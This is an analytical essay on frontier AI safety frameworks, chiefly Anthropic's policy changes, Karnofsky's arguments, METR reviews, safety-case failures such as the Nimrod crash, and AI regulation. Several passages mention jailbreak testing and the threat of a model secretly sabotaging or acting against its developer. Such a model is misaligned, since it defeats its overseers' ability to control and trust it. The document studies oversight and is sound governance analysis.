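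The process starts when the company publishes a goal and its leaders back it. The goal then becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else does too. When the safety team asks an engineer for help, it no longer has to convince them that terrorists might use the model, because the company has said it will do this work and the engineer's manager knows it has.

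Once the goal is public, it is harder for anyone to act in ways that endanger it. Suppose a sales manager asks an engineer to exempt a large customer from the filters. The engineer might well give in if there were no public goal and the two of them settled it alone, but a public goal allows the engineer to refuse and refer the request to someone who is accountable for the goal.

At Anthropic that person is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who regularly meets people from many departments and takes part in decisions across the company that might weaken its resistance to jailbreaks. Karnofsky reported to this officer and advised teams on what the policy required of them. Companies normally coordinate this way for a product launch, but Karnofsky has the strong impression that without the policy, Anthropic would not have done so for jailbreak resistance, which is such an unusual goal for a business.

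The last step is a written report. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it wanted to explain to its board and the public why it thought it met its own standard. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that writing it meant collecting information from many sources in one place. The company could then see much more clearly where its biggest weaknesses were and which parts of its argument mattered most.

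The report continued to affect decisions after Anthropic published it. Karnofsky says that when colleagues discuss an exemption or a change to the filters, someone often points out that "we'll have to explain why in our next update". The change is still allowed, but anyone proposing something that raises the risk has a little more work to do, which may deter them if their reason is weak.

Much of this is about effort, which is different from deliberation. A public goal can get hundreds of people to build something without any of them asking whether it is the right thing to build. The report, rather than the goal, makes people examine their reasoning. OpenAI's Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports could have the same effect, but most testimony about how such documents influence colleagues comes from Anthropic.

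### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky concludes that a good forcing function sets a goal that is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial.

Staff can meet an unambitious goal with work they would have done anyway. Some employees read part of the ASL-3 security standard as this kind of goal, while others thought it required something that Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

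People stop planning around a goal that is out of reach. Staff generally understood the next levels of the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the corresponding abilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it about as severely. The urgency of the earlier work disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

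A company can also achieve an ambitious goal and find that it should have worked on something else. The harder a policy pushes people toward the wrong goal, the more harm this mistake does. Karnofsky now wonders whether Anthropic put too much effort into preventing the theft of model weights and too little into the many small fixes that make a company generally secure. He also asks whether very strong resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics is better than moderate resistance on many.

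This last condition depends on prediction, because a company can't know that a goal will still be worth reaching in a year without some forecast of how models, attackers and safeguards will change. Judging frameworks by deliberation therefore still requires forecasting, but the forecasts can cover a shorter period and mistakes are easier to correct. A company can drop a bad one-year goal more easily than a threshold that rivals, regulators and employees have treated as a promise.

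The old goals came from asking what protections would make the risk low. Karnofsky admits he assumed that companies would object to anything impossible and would find the text easy to revise. For the goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, staff asked who would have to take part, whether those people thought the goal was doable, and in what circumstances the company would regret setting it. But a list of doable goals doesn't show how far the company is from being safe. To address this, Anthropic publishes separate recommendations for the whole industry and discusses the gap in its Risk Reports.

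### How a severe penalty can distort an assessment

Karnofsky argues that a threshold with drastic consequences puts pressure on a company's judgement. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down. This could have badly damaged the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

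A simple model shows how the pressure works. Say the company privately believes there is a probability *p* that its model has crossed a threshold. If the model has crossed and the company stays silent, it eventually pays a cost *L*, made up of scandal, lawsuits and whatever weight its leaders give to the harm itself. If it declares a crossing, it pays a cost *C* immediately, whether or not the model really crossed. Declaring is the better choice for the company only when

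*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose the company's loss from staying silent about a real crossing is 10. If its loss from declaring is 2, because it has to add some filters and annoy some customers, it will declare once it thinks a crossing is more than 20% likely. If declaring means halting development, for a loss of 8, it will wait until it is more than 80% sure. If the loss from declaring is more than 10, it will never declare, even when it is certain.

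Staff know what their estimate will trigger. If leadership doesn't want to act on an honest estimate of 60%, having it in writing is awkward, so people will look harder for reasons to make it 30%. This can happen without anyone lying, and it will make every later decision that uses the number worse.

In the model, reducing the penalty for declaring a crossing also makes the company's declarations less accurate, though it misses fewer dangerous AI models. Suppose a company assesses 100 AI models, with accurate probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so that 50 have crossed the threshold. With a penalty of 8 per declaration, the company declares 20 crossings, 18 of them correctly, and leaves 32 dangerous models undeclared. With a penalty of 2, it declares 80 crossings, 48 of them correctly, and misses only two. The total penalty is 160 in both cases.

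But a halt protects people better than a few filters do. If a halt prevents all the harm from a dangerous model, the severe rule prevents all the harm from 18 models. The mild rule does better only if its response prevents more than 18/48, or about 38%, of the harm from each model it catches. Good filters might well prevent that much of the harm from amateur weapon-makers. The case for milder consequences is weakest for the abilities that worry people most. Nobody knows how much harm a mild response would prevent from a model that could automate AI research and might act against its developer, and a pessimist could reasonably guess far less than 38%.

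There is little evidence for the model itself. The model fits Anthropic's activation of ASL-3, since the company took precautions without being sure it needed them and describes the burden on its operations as reasonable. As for the severe penalty, Karnofsky says he felt pressure, but there is no known case in which that pressure changed a decision.

### When somebody else does the judging

The model assumes that the company decides for itself whether a threshold has been crossed and bears all the losses that matter. An outside judge would not bear the losses from a halt, so its estimate should be less vulnerable to wishful thinking. It would also count harm to the public in full. Suppose that wrongly staying silent means a loss of 10 for the company but 100 for everyone together. Then even if the company loses 8 by declaring that the threshold has been crossed, it ought to do so once the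 probability of a crossing passes 8%.

A company will demand less certainty before it declares if declaring harms it less or if silence harms it more. Anthropic tried the first approach by dropping the pause, which would cut the harm of declaring from 8 to 2. Fines, or reviewers who are likely to expose a bad call, could instead raise the harm of silence from 10 to 40. Either change lowers the required probability to 20%, but only the second keeps the pause, so Karnofsky's diagnosis could be entirely correct without supporting his remedy.

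The remedy depends on his separate belief that a company shouldn't pause alone. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, he doesn't see the AI race as a coordination problem. He expects some competitors to see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also thinks there could be a long "grey zone" in which a company can't show that its models are safe or convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He thinks a pause during that period would look like a false alarm. Someone who thinks a leading company's pause would alarm governments into acting has much less reason to accept the remedy.

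Anthropic has since moved somewhat towards outside judgement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have and called this the key step towards making such commitments verifiable. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish its results. Evaluators are not supposed to hold shares in the company they evaluate.

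One early result fits the model poorly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Fear of triggering Anthropic's general pledge to pause can't explain the disagreement. That pledge was the heaviest penalty for declaring the threshold crossed, and Anthropic had dropped it five months before the date the assessment covered. The company may still have had other reasons not to declare, including bad publicity and its narrower promise to delay if it has a clear lead. The two organisations may also have read ambiguous evidence differently.

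### Deliberation that cannot end in "no"

If staff know that a model will be released whatever they write, they have an incentive to look for arguments for releasing it. Their report may become longer and more careful without affecting the decision. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's current policy, under which the company promises a strong argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. Amodei concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing of the company's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took the line as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

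Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, although METR agreed with it based on other evidence. Anthropic may have written the report knowing the answer it needed, as the critics fear, or it may have hurried a first attempt and happened to be right. The criticism did affect the text, since METR (2026) published its original review along with an updated one that reflected changes Anthropic was expected to make. But Anthropic was already using the models the report covered, so the criticism came too late to affect their release.

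The reports can be useful to outsiders even if they don't stop anything. Mowshowitz had doubted their value but admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrong, because the August 2026 edition disclosed so much that was new and alarming. A company that wanted only to justify itself would have left much of it out. Mowshowitz also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of that report but hadn't.

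Karnofsky replies to the critics that a company can still say no without having promised to. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but these depend on the politics and evidence of the moment, and he has little confidence that anyone could write them down well in advance. He has a private document on the subject. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These statements allow a company to refuse but give employees and the public no way to tell when it should.

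The same essay contains a more definite commitment. As an experiment, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this inadequate almost beyond words, and two weeks is indeed very little time to discover a serious problem. But the limit applies however good the argument for going faster may be, so Anthropic evidently still sees some use for fixed limits.

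### Whether softer goals still get work done

The second worry is about effort. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the end of the unilateral commitments among his complaints about Anthropic, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis whose authors at first reacted rather negatively, found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards. So the company kept its safeguards but removed much of the threat that was supposed to make it develop new ones.

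Karnofsky doubts that the threat accounted for much of the old policy's influence. In his experience, staff never put the policy ahead of everything else, and it influenced them mostly because everybody knew that leadership had publicly backed a goal. He argues that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews should still motivate people, and that more specific and realistic goals may make up for the weaker penalty, though he calls this an open question.

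The Roadmap has existed long enough for a first look. Anthropic logs every change to it and preserves the original wording and dates in *Previous goals*.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays people who discover them | January 1, 2027 | Anthropic completed it on October 6, 2026 |
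| Analyse how changes to its data retention could improve safeguards | April 1, 2026 | Staff finished the report on March 29, and Anthropic set no follow-up goal |
| Launch unconventional security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Two projects began. Anthropic moved one deadline from May 15 to September 30 and says it "broadly achieved" both |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour match its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Anthropic did part of the work and retired the goal on October 19 |

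The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could reach this goal. It compared an automated system with the best human submissions from the bounties, on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

The security projects are harder to judge. Anthropic delayed one because it wanted the same people to work on a broad range of ordinary improvements, which it expected would do more good. Karnofsky wanted a softer policy so that companies could make this kind of choice, but to outsiders the delay looks much like any other missed deadline. Anthropic also counted the project as broadly achieved after giving little attention to the physical security controls in the original plan.

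The constitution is Anthropic's public description of how its Claude models should behave. Staff built a process to check samples of training data against the constitution, but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. That was sensible. But Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended, and it retired the goal without replacing it. Retiring the goal would have been harder if missing it had meant halting development.

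Softer goals have therefore produced some work, including one result that was ahead of schedule. But Anthropic did all the grading, and nobody can observe what it would have done in the same eight months under the old policy. It also decided that another dated goal for data retention wouldn't help, because other internal processes would move the work forward. If that is true of other goals too, the Roadmap may deserve less credit than its record suggests.

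### Staff who already care

Karnofsky mostly accepts the objection that all this depends on having the right people. He doesn't think anyone understands AI risk well enough to write a policy that would improve a company where nobody valued safety. Such a company could adopt Anthropic's current rules and publish a worthless Risk Report and Roadmap on time. Karnofsky hopes that readers will compare what companies publish, so that a good report from one puts pressure on the others, and that outside pressure will lead indifferent companies to hire people who care about safety. The strength of that pressure will depend on how worried people are about AI.

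*Have we already lost?* (2026), by a co-author of METR's original post on these policies, is less hopeful. It describes OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies as probably the next best after Anthropic's, but substantially less strict about when deployment could continue, and says many other companies' policies don't mention ending deployment at all. OpenAI's preparedness team also seems to have lost a fair number of people. Karnofsky's mechanism needs someone at every step who will refuse the exemption, take the argument to a senior colleague or write down the weak point, so the same document will have much less effect if those people leave.

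This makes it difficult to compare frameworks by the deliberation they force. A good result may be due more to the staff than to the text, and a company can lose its staff without changing its policy. Thresholds also depend on honest testers, but an outsider with access to the model can at least repeat a test.

### What would count as deliberation that mattered

Meetings and long documents prove little, so the standard has to be more demanding. Deliberation mattered if it meets four conditions:

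1. It took place before the decision was final.
2. It produced evidence that staff would not otherwise have gathered, or an objection that somebody had to answer in writing.
3. The people who assessed the risk could disagree without harming their own interests.
4. It changed the decision or the safeguards, or the record states what evidence would have changed them.

A report written after release can meet the first condition only for the next model, which is a limitation of any periodic review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues including Karnofsky (2025), is a useful example of recorded objections. It concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models contributing to catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released it with one review by other employees and another by METR, so readers can see where the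 reviewers disagreed and judge the answers for themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, and making clear who is accountable for acting on the results. Anthropic's policy for reporting violations of its framework prohibits retaliation. Neither measure guarantees that people will speak up, but without them, a lack of objections from staff is very weak evidence that they have no concerns.

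Records of decisions are the hardest to obtain. Anthropic's first Risk Report has one section on how the company weighs overall risks and benefits and another on its past decisions about development and deployment. According to the table of contents, both fit on page 91, after 90 pages of mostly risk assessment. A first report has few past decisions to cover, but later ones should include the alternatives the company considered and why it rejected them.

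One approval without changes doesn't show that a review was empty, because sometimes the original plan is right. A long run of them is stronger evidence. If a careful process would change something in 15% of releases, the chance that it would leave 20 in a row untouched is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. A company with that record might have a good explanation, such as staff fixing problems before the formal review began. It could support that explanation with earlier drafts and dated objections if it had kept them.

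## The case that safety documents are mostly for show

Since the 1970s, some sociologists have argued that organisations adopt policies, offices and procedures largely because outsiders expect them to, and that the work then carries on much as before. This can happen without anyone lying. If the argument applies to AI companies, a framework could have well-chosen thresholds, long review meetings and thorough records and still make little difference to what engineers build, with every release approved unchanged.

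### How paperwork comes apart from work

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations have departments, policies and written procedures partly because these earn them legitimacy. A firm with the expected programmes and professionals looks modern and responsible, which helps it attract resources and defend itself against claims of negligence, whether or not the programmes achieve anything. Meyer and Rowan were trying to explain why researchers who studied real organisations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to reveal much, when most scholars assumed that formal structure existed because it coordinated work efficiently.

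The rules that outsiders respect sometimes don't suit the work. Enforcing them strictly would then slow the work down, abandoning them would lose the organisation its support, and inspecting the work closely would expose the mismatch publicly. So managers leave the rules in place, let professionals sort out the practical problems informally, and avoid measuring results. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. A hospital, for instance, counts the patients it treats and tries to ignore how many it cures. Colleagues assume that everyone else is doing their job, and tactfully overlook signs to the contrary. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraudulent, since the same people often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

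Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where results are hard to judge, such as in research and development units. A customer can inspect a car and reject it, but it is harder to tell whether a school has produced a good graduate. A safety framework is supposed to prevent a catastrophe, and it is harder still to tell whether it has done so. They also predicted that organisations in one industry would have similar structures but quite different practices. AI companies' published frameworks do share many elements, but that would also be true if the companies had copied a good idea and were using it.

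### Plans for disasters that nobody can control

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for events such as reactor meltdowns, nuclear attacks and huge oil spills. He called these plans "fantasy documents" and argued that they had no chance of succeeding but reassured the public, and the organisations that wrote them, that somebody was in control.

The idea came from Alaska, where Clarke went after an Exxon tanker ran aground in 1989. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, an essay written during the 2010 BP spill, Clarke recalls that the oil industry had claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons in about two months. One of the industry's breakdowns showed what would happen to 4,000 barrels of oil. Skimmers would collect 1,000, and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore. The rest would evaporate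 or disperse. In total, the industry expected to recover 62.5% of the oil. Clarke would have called 20% a success, and knew of no open-water response that had recovered that much.

The planners got these numbers by taking assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, and barely adjusting them for a huge one. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, thought its main contribution was to show how such borrowing turns an unknown danger into an acceptable risk. For example, an electricity company that knows how to cope with storms adapts its storm plan to a nuclear accident. Regulators, courts, consultants and protest groups influence the plan as well as executives, and in Alaska the government approved it. Guillén suspected that these documents do harm, and complained that Clarke never settled whether they are harmless or make organisations less vigilant. Clarke did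 accept that realistic planning had reduced the damage from some disasters.

A sceptic can find similar borrowing in AI frameworks. Companies have experience of stopping people from extracting dangerous answers and can measure how often they succeed, but they have no comparable experience of containing a model that works against its developers and is better at research than they are. A policy that gives both problems a threshold, a list of safeguards and an approval process makes containment look more manageable than anyone knows it to be. But Anthropic admits in its policy that it can't promise some protections alone, an admission missing from the Alaskan plans.

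### Auditing the checks instead of the work

Independent audits often fail to expose decoupling or a fantasy plan. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained why in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they examine the system it uses to check itself. The organisation responds by producing the records that auditors like to see. The auditor can then confirm that a control exists and that somebody signed for it, without learning whether it works. Power called this a ritual because it mainly provides comfort, yet people usually ask for more auditing after a disaster.

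In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), the English judge Charles Haddon-Cave describes the same problem in railways. He quotes a former railway inspector, who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Anthropic has arranged for an audit of roughly this kind. According to GovAI, an outside party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments. A company could pass such a review while relying on a poor argument for safety. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports differ because METR disputes the arguments themselves.

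### The Nimrod safety case

Haddon-Cave investigated a case in which a safety document failed almost completely. On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. The crew reported a fire warning eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The aircraft exploded before it could land, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a very hot duct. The designers had fitted that duct decades earlier in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system.

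The government asked Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to review what had gone wrong, and he reported in October 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his summary. Since 2002, regulations had required a safety case for every military aircraft, to find and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

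BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was among them. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team, which had not read them carefully either, later rated H73 as "Tolerable". Few of the crews and engineers who operated the aircraft knew the safety case existed. In November 2004, while the work was still under way, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

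Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw no reason to search hard for hazards and treated the safety case as paperwork. They were also under financial pressure. One former senior officer told the review that by 2004, "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Haddon-Cave concluded that the ministry's team had "outsourced its thinking". In a 2017 speech he said that the ministry had outsourced the entire safety case, but his review shows that its own staff carried out the last phase and misjudged the fatal hazard. Moving all the work in-house would therefore not have been enough unless the staff were also prepared to question the answer.

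The misplaced confidence among the three organisations fits Meyer and Rowan's account, and QinetiQ's signature fits Power's. But Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Engineers could have dealt with the Nimrod's duct if anyone had told them to, whereas nobody could have recovered most of the oil in the spills Clarke discusses.

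Haddon-Cave therefore recommended keeping safety cases but changing how people wrote them. He wanted short documents, written in-house with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "Risk Cases", because someone asked to show that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is. Engineering specialists at the University of York had advised him that a good case argues that the risks are under control and points out where they aren't. In 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable", provided people used them as an aid to thinking.

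One crash can't show how often such documents fail. Investigators examine the safety cases behind accidents and rarely those that prompted someone to fix a hazard. The wider evidence is thin. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases are effective as a regulatory tool. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but practitioners also write them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that staff who treat the exercise as paperwork tend to write the case after the fact, when confirmation bias is strongest. An AI company that starts its risk assessment after announcing a launch date would run the same risk.

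### Rules that require a plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) set out a more hopeful theory in *Management-Based Regulation*. A regulator that wants cleaner air can tell factories which equipment to install, or it can limit their emissions. It can also require each factory to study its own hazards, write a plan for reducing them with measures it chooses itself, and keep records of whether the plan is working. Coglianese and Lazer call this last approach management-based regulation.

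A firm usually knows more than the government about its own risks and how to reduce them cheaply. Staff may also find the firm's own rules more reasonable than the government's, and so follow them more faithfully. Coglianese and Lazer expected the approach to work best where firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and where regulators struggle to measure the results, and both conditions apply to frontier AI.

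However, Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupling, too, was likely when results are hard to measure. The same difficulty is therefore a reason to require plans under one theory and a reason not to believe them under the other. The experience of industries where planning is compulsory helps show which theory is right.

Food safety is the best-known example. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Until then, inspectors had relied heavily on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Under HACCP, a firm maps each stage of production and lists what could go wrong there. It then picks the points where it can control a hazard and sets a limit for each.

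A plant that makes cooked ham might choose cooking as a control point and set a minimum temperature for the centre of the meat. It must set out in its plan how often staff will check the temperature and what they will do if a batch falls short, including how they will find the cause and keep bad ham off the market. The government doesn't approve the plan beforehand, but its inspectors can read the plan and the temperature records, take their own samples, and penalise the plant if either the plan or the ham is inadequate.

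### When required planning worked and when it faded

The early results were good. Rose, Hill and colleagues (2002), who worked for the Department of Agriculture, reported its tests for Salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, from 1998 to 2000. About 10% of broiler chickens tested positive, compared with about 20% in a survey before the new rule. The rate in ground beef also fell by about half. These declines can't all be credited to the planning requirement, because the department introduced a limit on Salmonella and its own testing programme at the same time, and no plants without the rule were available for comparison.

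The improvement in chickens then partly reversed, and by 2005 the rate had climbed to about 16%, although the plants still had their plans. The department responded by concentrating its tests on the weaker plants and later publishing their names, and by 2008 the rate had fallen to about 7%. The plans evidently did not keep the chickens clean without outside pressure over the results.

*Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) had a stronger design. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required manufacturers to review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear compared how toxic releases changed over time at just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. This helps separate the effect of the laws from national trends, such as cleaner technology or a recession.

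Plants that had to plan cut their releases more than other plants did. The usual estimate of the extra reduction is about 30%, and it faded after roughly six years. These plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process to use less of a chemical. One plausible reason for the fading is that a factory's first serious review finds cheap improvements and later reviews find fewer. Plants may also have learned to produce an acceptable plan with less effort. Both explanations would produce the same decline, but the first is a sign that planning succeeded, while the second is what Meyer and Rowan would predict.

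One weakness of the figures is that companies report their own releases. A law that makes managers look more closely could raise the reported total while actual pollution falls. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring by regulators can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators can verify the reports.

Planning without penalties has a poorer record. Coglianese and Nash (2006) compare a legal requirement for chemical plants with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme. Both tried to change how firms managed risk. King and Lenox (2000) found no evidence that Responsible Care's members reduced their emissions faster than other chemical firms, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. The programme had no real sanctions at the time and may have attracted firms that wanted a better reputation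 without much extra work. It is probably the closest historical parallel to the voluntary AI frameworks of 2023 and 2024.

### Laws that require AI frameworks

GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is almost purely management-based regulation. It applies in full to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds, safeguards and internal governance. The state does not choose the thresholds or approve the document.

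The California law also requires some of the records an inspector would want. Companies must publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Employees who disclose serious dangers have legal protection. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

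New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The governor and legislature agreed to bring it close to California's law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates a dedicated office within the state's financial regulator.

On paper, the EU's system is the most like food inspection. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. They also submit a report on each covered model, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and agree not to proceed if it isn't. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover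 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Making a document compulsory doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers reacted to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but didn't define compliance. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Over time, judges began to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman's account, the classic theory of symbolic compliance, adds to Meyer and Rowan's the idea that companies can influence the standard by which courts later judge them.

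AI companies have had an unusually good opportunity to do this because legislators drew on documents the companies wrote. SB 53 partly guards against empty promises by requiring companies to follow their frameworks, but a company can fully comply with a framework that demands little.

### More careful or more guarded

GovAI notes that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its obligations under the new laws. The framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which is a risk category in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic presents the older, voluntary policy as its view of best practice, which may go further than the law or differ from it.

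A sceptic will see decoupling in this arrangement, with a cautious text for the regulator and a more inspiring one that nobody can enforce. There is also a good reason to keep the documents separate, because it lets Anthropic set more ambitious goals in public. It missed or retired some of its Roadmap goals in 2026. If each missed date had broken the law, its lawyers would probably have advised it to publish only goals it was sure to meet.

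The separation is incomplete, though, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a company makes them. Anthropic therefore has some legal exposure for a Risk Report it publishes under its voluntary policy. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which should protect an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong.

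This prohibition gives companies a reason to check their claims, but they also have reasons to be guarded. A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, and lawyers in a later lawsuit could quote any frank assessment the company had written down. Suppose an engineer writes in a memo that a filter will probably fail against skilled attackers, and the company releases the model anyway. If an attack succeeds, the memo will look bad in court. The company could respond by improving the filter, or by telling engineers not to put such worries in writing.

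The size of the fine probably matters less than the chance of exposure. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the largest developers would hardly notice it. Under the European maximum, a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million. But even a large fine will encourage silence if officials can punish only what a company admits. The pollution research suggests that accurate reporting depends on verification, so access to models and internal records may do more than higher penalties to make companies candid.

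Nobody has measured how these laws affect what AI companies write. The little evidence there is does not suggest the laws have silenced Anthropic. The company published its first Risk Report within two months of SB 53 taking effect, and Mowshowitz found the August 2026 edition unexpectedly revealing. But Anthropic published those reports voluntarily, and a company that discloses only what the law requires might behave differently.

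### How far the comparison with AI holds

Food regulators knew what share of chickens carried Salmonella, and pollution regulators knew how many pounds of chemicals plants had reported. New figures arrived often enough to reveal a failing plan. Bennear could compare thousands of plants under different laws, whereas only about a dozen companies have published frontier AI frameworks. Nobody can tell from one year without a catastrophe whether a framework reduced the annual chance of one from 2% to 1%, because even at 2%, 98 years in 100 would pass without one.

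Inspectors also had an easier job in those industries. An official who samples ham knows what to test for. To evaluate an argument that an AI model won't sabotage its developer's research, a reviewer needs rare expertise, deep access to the model and some independence from the few companies that employ most of the experts.

The comparison is better for safeguards against human misuse. Officials could measure how often skilled testers get past a company's filters and how quickly the company fixes the weaknesses. They could repeat the tests without warning and publish the results, as the Department of Agriculture did with chicken plants. Judging by the record of compulsory planning elsewhere, a framework backed by such tests would have a fair chance of changing what companies do.

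There is no similar count for a model that might secretly act against its developer or speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. Testers can run small experiments, but the oil industry could too, and it learned very little about the open sea from its success in sheltered water. The sceptics' case is strongest for these dangers. The Nimrod is also a warning, because 30 years without a disaster had persuaded its engineers that they didn't need to look for hazards. AI companies release new models every few months, so they have more chances to look again, but also to reuse the last report.

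## How well the thresholds have predicted

The biology thresholds have been tested the longest. Since 2023, AI companies have asked, in much the same terms, whether each new model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared six companies' frameworks and found slight variations on this threshold. Every company described the help with a word such as "significant" or "meaningful", so its staff had to decide how much help qualified. The companies also used different baselines. Anthropic compared a model with what people could find online in 2023, and OpenAI compared it with the tools of 2021.

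### Why passing the quick tests settled so little

At first the test results were clear, because models did worse than human experts. By early 2025 models had caught up. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). Most of the tests were short written problems, which are easy to run on every new model, and language models had become very good at them. But, as Karnofsky had pointed out, coaching a novice through laboratory work is much harder than solving such problems.

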